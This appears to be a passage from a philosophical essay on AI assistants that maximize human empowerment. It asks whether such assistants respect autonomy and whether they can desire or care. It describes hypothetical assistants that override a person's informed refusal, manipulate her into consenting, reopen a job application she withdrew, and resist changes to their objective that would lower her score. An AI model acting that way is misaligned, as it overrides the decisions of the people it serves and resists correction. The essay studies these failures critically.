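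Other philosophers think autonomy depends mainly on whether a person's motives are her own. Harry Frankfurt contrasted an addict who wishes she didn't want the drug with one who is glad to want it. On his account, only the second identifies with the desire that moves her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a strict version of this view counts the second addict as autonomous even if she couldn't resist the drug.

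The measures don't distinguish Frankfurt's willing addict from his unwilling one. If both take the drug every evening and would do so whatever they wanted, each has an effective empowerment of 0 and an individual power of 0 bits. Each has 1 bit of empowerment if the designer lists abstaining among the addict's possible actions.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes an objection to Frankfurt's account. Someone brought up to obey her husband may also have learned to approve of her wish to obey. If that approval needs checking too, it seems to need a further approval, and so on without end. Gerald Dworkin therefore required that a person's reflection on her motives be free of manipulation. John Christman asked whether she would have resisted the process that formed her desire if she had paid attention to it. None of the three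 measures records how a person came to have her desires.

| Condition | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Individual power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate options | In part: counts outcomes, however trivial | In part: depends on which options she uses | In part: counts goals on the designer's list |
| Mental abilities | No | No: random choices can score highest | In part: how reliably she pursues a given goal |
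| Freedom from coercion | In part: falls if a threat leaves fewer outcomes | In part: falls if she always gives in, but also if she forms a habit | In part: falls if a threat puts goals out of reach |
| Freedom from manipulation | No | In part: falls if her choices become predictable | In part: covers lies about how to reach a goal |
| Motives that are her own | No | No | No |

The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on moral and political philosophy distinguishes freedom, which concerns the ability to act, from autonomy, which concerns whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic. By that distinction, these scores come closer to measuring freedom than autonomy.

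Adding this last condition to the score could make things worse, because the assistant could then score higher by changing her motives or her opinion of them. Respecting this part of her autonomy, by leaving her motives alone, would be easier for the assistant than maximizing it.

### A Kantian assistant

Immanuel Kant held that people can act for moral reasons and not just to get what they want, and that others owe them respect because of this capacity. Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, applies this to AI assistants that learn people's preferences. In her example, a patient refuses a treatment because she fears the pain, although she knows the treatment would be best for her overall. Wright worries that an assistant designed to satisfy preferences would conclude that the patient "really" wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into having it.

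A Kantian assistant would also see that she needs the treatment, but it wouldn't mistake her need for a decision to have it. It would respect her refusal first and help her overcome her fear second. Wright thinks the preference-satisfying assistant reverses this order. It would help with her fear so that she went along quietly, and would value her agreement only as a means to her overall good.

This criticism may be unfair to preference-based assistants, since a good model of her preferences could include a strong wish to make her own medical decisions. Wright answers that such an assistant would still treat her like a child who refuses her medicine. The criticism applies more clearly to an empowerment-maximizing assistant, which gives her refusal no weight.

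Wright's order of priorities is easy to specify in an assistant's design. The assistant first rules out treating the patient without her consent, then looks for the most helpful of the remaining actions. It might offer to explain the pain relief or to find a doctor who will go slowly. If she tells it to drop the subject, it must also limit how often it tries again, out of respect for her will.

### Floors, weights and refusals

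Designers could keep empowerment in the objective while limiting what the assistant may do to increase it. One such limit, in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, forbids any fall in people's long-term power. Heitzig and Potham warn that this limit might be impossible to satisfy. For example, if a person is gradually losing her sight, her power may fall whatever the assistant does. A designer could instead require the assistant to leave her with at least as much power as she would have had if it had done nothing.

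Both floors concern how much power she has, not what the assistant does to her, so neither is a side constraint. The first could require the assistant to stop her from giving up options. The second would let her give them up but forbid the assistant to help. Both would allow the assistant to override her refusal if doing so left her with more power. To respect her decisions, either floor would need an exception for losses of power she has asked for and a ban on gains she has refused.

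If empowerment is only one term in the assistant's objective, the assistant can trade away the user's choices for other gains. Suppose it earns 10 points for each bit of her empowerment and loses 50 points if it ignores a refusal. It would close off a 1-bit choice to finish a task worth 11 points, as long as she hadn't told it not to. Raising the weight to 100 points per bit would prevent this, but would also make the assistant quicker to overrule her. It would ignore a refusal whenever doing so gained her more than half a bit, instead of more than 5 bits. The designer could raise the penalty too, but a large enough gain would still outweigh any finite penalty.

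A third design uses empowerment to decide what help to offer and lets the person turn it down. *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026) includes such a rule. The AI may offer help and information but must not override a competent person's informed refusal, even of life-saving help. It must also never use its power to support one person's choice against another's. The rule is part of a larger, unorthodox proposal to give AI systems an engineered worldview called Simulation Theology, but a designer could adopt the rule without that worldview.

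The assistant still has to recognize a competent refusal. If it took every decision it disagreed with as a sign of incompetence, the rule would protect only the decisions it approved of. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on autonomy in moral and political philosophy describes a basic autonomy that most adults have. This suggests that the assistant should presume an adult is competent unless it has specific evidence otherwise. Barilan (2011), in *Respect for Personal Autonomy, Human Dignity, and the Problems of Self-Directedness*, goes further, arguing that coercively suppressing even the irrational, self-harming acts of competent people offends their dignity.

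Someone who is unconscious can't consent or refuse, so the designer needs a default. The assistant could follow any instructions the person left and otherwise give emergency help, which most people would probably want. For less clear cases, *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) suggests training assistants on people's judgments of how an ideal assistant should behave, including how it should respect the values of the person it helps. This would add standards that an empowerment score lacks, but the assistant would also learn any paternalism in those judgments.

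If an assistant can increase a person's empowerment by 2 bits only with her consent, it has an incentive to talk her into agreeing, and the measures penalize this weakly or not at all. A designer could limit the assistant to one offer and one explanation unless she asks for more, though she would then sometimes miss help that she would have accepted on the third attempt.

Darwall ties respect to being accountable to the person whose choice it is, but it isn't clear that a user could hold a machine accountable. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the obligation to the user on the developer, who controls how the assistant behaves and what it remembers. He argues that developers owe users the duties of a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act loyally for another person. These duties are loyalty, care, good faith and candour, and they hold whether or not the user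 suffers harm. A user whose assistant betrayed her trust could therefore have a complaint against its developer even if she ended up with more options, just as the daughter could complain about her parents even if the broccoli did her good.

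## What an empowerment-maximizing machine wants

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* calls its assistants "intrinsically motivated to assist humans" and compares them to a good parent, who helps a child make decisions that matter instead of prescribing an outcome. But a parent wants this for one particular child, while an assistant that maximizes empowerment may want something different, if it wants anything.

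The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She might own a cup of tea without drinking it, or she might drink one, and either could happen soon or years from now. We know what she wants when we know which of these would satisfy her. An assistant's desire might be satisfied by a high number in its memory, by a strong link between someone's actions and what follows, or by a particular person being able to live as she has decided to. These usually occur together, so to tell which one the assistant wants, we need cases where one occurs without the others.

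### Desire as what drives learning

Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, describes three main views of what is essential to desire: that it leads to action, that it involves pleasure, or that it opens us to learning from rewards. Schroeder defends the third. The philosopher Warren Quinn gives one reason to look beyond action. He describes a man who turns on every radio he comes across, but gets no pleasure from this and can give no reason for it. The man is disposed to turn radios on, but he doesn't seem to want them on.

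Schroeder and the philosopher Nomy Arpaly proposed that to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward, where a reward is whatever triggers a certain kind of learning. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober, 2024) explains how this learning works. The brain stores a value for each kind of thing it has met, uses these values to predict how much reward is coming, and compares the prediction with what arrives. If more arrives than predicted, the difference strengthens the behaviour that led there, and if less arrives, the behaviour weakens.

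In Arpaly and Schroeder's example, Juan is learning to dance, and his partner smiles when he steps back at the right moment. Suppose his brain predicted a reward of 2 and the smile brings 5. The difference of 3 makes him more likely to take that step next time. Once he fully expects the smile, the difference is 0 and he learns nothing more from it. He still wants his partner's approval, even when he is asleep, because his brain is still set up to treat signs of approval as rewards.

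In people, Schroeder identifies this system with a brain circuit that releases dopamine. But Pober characterizes it by its inputs, its outputs and the calculation between them, so a machine could in principle have one too.

A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* treats two meanings of "reward" as one. In ordinary speech, a reward is something a person deserves or knowingly works for, while in learning theory it is anything that strengthens behaviour. The objection matters even more for machines, because researchers call a number a reward when they use it in training, and the name doesn't show that the machine wants anything.

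### A network trained on the score

Suppose designers train a network on small grids like the ones Du and colleagues used, where a box next to the person always cuts her off from somewhere. The network's reward is her empowerment. It could learn either to increase the number of squares she can reach or to keep boxes away from her. Both would earn the same rewards, so the designers couldn't tell from the rewards which it had learned.

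Suppose the network is then used in a building where a box fills a gap in the floor. With the box there, the person can cross the gap and reach 16 squares, which gives her 4 bits of empowerment. If the assistant drags the box away, she can reach only 8 squares, which gives her 3 bits. A network that had learned to increase the number of reachable squares would leave the box in place, but one that had learned to keep boxes away from people would remove it. Designers could rule out the second network by adding gaps to the training grids, but many other learned rules would fit the new grids too.

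If the network were still learning, the reward theory would favour the view that it wants empowerment. Removing the box would bring a lower reward than the network predicted, which would weaken its tendency to move boxes. That tendency therefore looks like a habit that serves a desire for empowerment. The review of Schroeder's book explains that, on this theory, an intrinsic desire must be able to keep producing reward signals even when its object no longer accompanies something else. A desire for clear space around the person would stop producing them once clear space no longer came with more options.

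However, the theory also requires the machine to represent what it wants. In Du and colleagues' lunar-landing game, the bonus was the variance proxy, which comes from simulated random commands and would be the same if nobody were at the controls. At most, the copilot wanted the lander to be somewhere from which random commands would scatter it widely.

The contrastive method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is a better candidate, because it trains a model of how much the person's action changes what happens later, and that model drives the assistant's learning. But the procedure returns only the assistant's policy, not the model. If designers deploy the policy without further training, the assistant resembles the man with the radios, in that it moves boxes without learning anything from the results.

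Pober's revision of the theory might change this verdict. He describes Marge, who has never tasted frog legs and finds the thought of them disgusting. She tries some to be polite and loves them. Her reward system would have responded to the taste all along, so the original theory seems to imply that she already wanted it. Pober instead identifies a desire with the reward system's expectation that something will be rewarding.

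Du and colleagues' copilot estimates the total reward each command will lead to, and it could keep doing so after training stopped. On Pober's version, it might therefore still have desires. But its single number for each command combines the value of a good landing with the value of the bonus, so we can't tell from it what the copilot wants the command for.

The network's training history does not settle what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes theories on which a desire is a state with the job of producing certain results, even if it sometimes fails to. Training preserved the network's tendency to move boxes because it raised the person's empowerment. On such a theory, we could say that the tendency's job is to raise empowerment, and that dragging away the box in the gap is a malfunction. But we could also say that its job is to clear boxes away, since clearing boxes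 and raising empowerment always coincided in training.

### A planner that calculates the score

The assistant in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is a planner that calculates people's power from a model of the world whenever it acts. If each square counts as a possible goal, removing the box from the gap would lower the person's power from 4 bits to 3, so the assistant would usually leave the box where it was. It could do this the first time it encountered a gap, as long as its model included the fact that people can't walk across one.

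We know this planner's aim without studying its past, because the empowerment measure is part of the calculation that selects its actions. Yet under the reward theory the planner has no desires, because it works backwards from the possible endings and doesn't need to learn from rewards. Since the same theory implies that a network whose aim is unclear does have a desire, we have good reason not to rely on the theory alone when judging machines.

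*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* sets a different standard. It argues that artificial systems that learn from rewards meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that also search ahead using a model of their environment can do something closer to acting for reasons. The planner is best at looking ahead, so by this standard it is a stronger candidate for agency than a network that has only learned which response to give in each situation.

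### From the score to the person

A planner can also avoid pursuing a high empowerment score for its own sake. Suppose a faulty sensor could report that every door is open. A planner that predicts which doors the person could really open gains nothing from the false report, because it aims at her influence over what happens, though this leaves open whether it cares about her. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* warns of a related problem, in which an assistant that can limit its own observations exploits this to earn reward.

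Harry Frankfurt held that a person who cares about something is invested in it, so she gains when it flourishes and loses when it is harmed. In his later work on love, which he considered a kind of caring, he added that love is for a particular individual. Someone who wants to help the poor could choose at random among people who are poor enough, but a parent who loves her child would not accept a similar child in exchange.

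Frankfurt also thought that caring depends on the ability to have desires about one's own desires. An assistant that maximizes someone's empowerment would welcome a change to its objective that increased her empowerment, even if the new version ignored her empowerment and raised it by accident. It would usually resist a change that left her with less, but that doesn't show that it has such desires. Few parents, by contrast, would take a pill that ended their love for a child, even if the child would have more opportunities afterwards.

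The planner does have something that resembles vulnerability to loss. It tries to reduce the total of people's shortfalls, and a person's shortfall gets smaller as their power grows. Suppose it serves two people, and one has so much power that her shortfall is close to 0. The planner can leave the other with either 1 bit of power or 1.5 bits from now on, which makes his shortfall 0.25 or 0.125. With an inequality parameter of 2, the other aversion parameters at 1 and the degree of maximization at 5, it favours leaving him with 1.5 bits by 32 to 1.

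Then she dies but stays on the planner's list with 0 bits. Her shortfall of 1 raises the two totals to 1.25 and 1.125, and the odds drop to about 1.7 to 1, so the planner is now much less reliable at helping the survivor. Deleting her name from the list would remove this effect, and a bedridden stranger with 0 bits would produce the same one, though an observer might mistake it for grief.

In the philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia summarizes it, caring about someone includes acting for her welfare for its own sake, paying attention to how she is doing, feeling fear when she is in danger, and feeling relief when she is safe. The planner tracks her options closely, but nothing in its design gives it fear or relief.

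The talk *Desire homuncularism* argues that complex desires about the world must be built out of simpler ones, and that systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, seem to lack this structure. They have no "skin in the game". A planner that calculates people's power seems to be in the same position, though the argument depends on whether complex desires need to be built from simpler ones.

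### Offering a substitute

A more practical version of the question is what an assistant would accept as a substitute for the person's own decision, or for the person.

Suppose a woman has turned down a job abroad that would have given her many more options, because she wants to have a child now. She has thought about it for a year and knows what she is giving up. The assistant handles her mail and could reopen the application, but that would put a higher empowerment score ahead of her considered decision. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* acknowledges that having a child leaves a family with fewer options, such as where to go on holiday, and says that assistants shouldn't get in the way of that choice.

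For the test to work, the assistant must expect that she would never find out about an override. Otherwise, it might respect her refusal only to keep her trust and influence her later. Researchers would have to repeat the test, because a planner that maximizes softly sometimes takes the lower-scoring action, so a single act of restraint could be chance. With a planner, they could also read the scores directly. If an assistant passes because its designers have forbidden it to override refusals, the result shows the limits they set but little about the assistant's objective.

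In the other test, we replace the person with anything else that has actions, since the definition of empowerment mentions only actions and the states that follow them. A device that randomly presses one of two buttons, each of which opens a different door, has 1 bit of effective empowerment, the same as a person who presses them at random. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* notes that its objective for one person can equally be seen as maximizing the empowerment of every agent outside the assistant.

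Du and colleagues made a substitution of this kind, though not as a test. To speed up learning, they first trained each copilot for 500 games with a simulated pilot that tended to repeat its last command. They then replaced the simulated pilot with a human player and continued training with the same objective.

Heitzig and Potham's planner is designed to treat people as interchangeable. If one person has 3 bits of empowerment and another has 1, swapping their positions leaves its score unchanged. If the swap also gave the weaker of them an extra tenth of a bit, the planner would favour it. A parent would not treat two children's lives this way.

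A designer can easily restrict the objective to one person, but the assistant then needs a way to identify her. If it relies on her account, it will work just as hard for her brother when he logs in to it. Even an assistant that always recognized her might not care about her. A debt collector also pursues one particular person and accepts no substitute, but need not care about that person.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* points out that changing a sign in the objective would produce an assistant that minimizes a person's empowerment, which someone could use against political opponents. The assistant's detailed knowledge of what she can do would serve either purpose. A friend and an enemy may also know the same things about her, but a friend has many other attitudes that would conflict with turning against her, while only the sign of the objective prevents the assistant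 from working against her.

### Whether the tests ask too much

A good nurse might fail the second test, because she goes to whichever patient needs her most and would do the same for a different set of patients. This seems to be a form of concern, even if it isn't love, and Frankfurt's example of helping the poor allows for it. Being willing to help someone else instead is therefore weak evidence against caring. Refusal is a better test, because the nurse would still listen if a patient sent her away.

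A defender could also say that caring requires only reliable help. According to the most widely held theory of desire, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever you believe will bring it about. On that theory, an assistant disposed to do whatever will increase a person's options wants her to have more options, whether or not it feels anything.

This is a reasonable answer to someone who insists that desire requires feelings, but it doesn't address the test of refusal, which is itself a test of dispositions. When she turns options down, an assistant that wants her to have more options will act differently from one that wants her to live as she has decided to. On a dispositional theory, the empowerment-maximizing assistant can have a desire, but that desire isn't for her to have the final say.

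Defenders can reply that people also use rough proxies to respect each other. A surgeon relies on a signed consent form even though a patient may sign without reading it, and we don't conclude from this that the surgeon cares only about signatures.

The difference shows when the proxy fails. If the surgeon learns that the patient misunderstood the form, she should stop and explain, because the form matters to her as a sign of the patient's decision. An assistant that maximizes empowerment may correct an error in its estimate of a person's options. But if the person says she no longer wants more options, the assistant has no reason to abandon the score, because raising it is the final aim. Some officials treat forms the same way, and we tend to think they show less respect for people.

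### What other theories of desire would find

According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) emphasize that on this view even very simple creatures can have beliefs and desires, and consciousness isn't required. Interpretationists can avoid attributing desires to a thermometer by adding, as Daniel Dennett does, that the attribution must explain more than treating the thing as a physical system or an artifact would.

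An interpretationist might attribute desires to Du and colleagues' copilot, but not necessarily the ones its designers hoped for. When the empowerment bonus was too large, the copilot hovered, which fits a desire to keep the lander steady better than a desire for the pilot to be in control.

Theories that tie desire to pleasure are much stricter. On one version, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to have happened. On this view, if machines can't be conscious, none of these assistants wants anything. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, find such theories less plausible. They argue that we could know that visiting advanced aliens had beliefs and desires while remaining unsure whether they were conscious.

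Some philosophers distinguish genuine desires from compulsions, because satisfying a compulsion doesn't seem to make a life go better. A machine's urge to raise a number regardless of what the person says looks somewhat like a compulsion. But the talk *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* introduces two theories of the distinction, and both suggest that AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all.

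A machine's desires might also be richer than any of these scores. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which combine a language model with a written memory and the ability to make plans. In one simulated town, an agent's description included the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. The agent invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the best candidate for a desire in such an agent is a sentence in its memory that states what it desires.

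A designer could write there that the agent wants Maria to have more control over her life. This sentence names a particular person, and most people would take control over one's life to include deciding to give up some options. An agent that followed the sentence as most people understand it could pass both tests.

The words may or may not mean this to the agent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions from several theories of representation. Even so, if designers later trained the agent to maximize an empowerment score, it might keep the sentence about Maria in its memory while learning to reopen applications she had withdrawn. The sentence would then be poor evidence of what the agent wanted.
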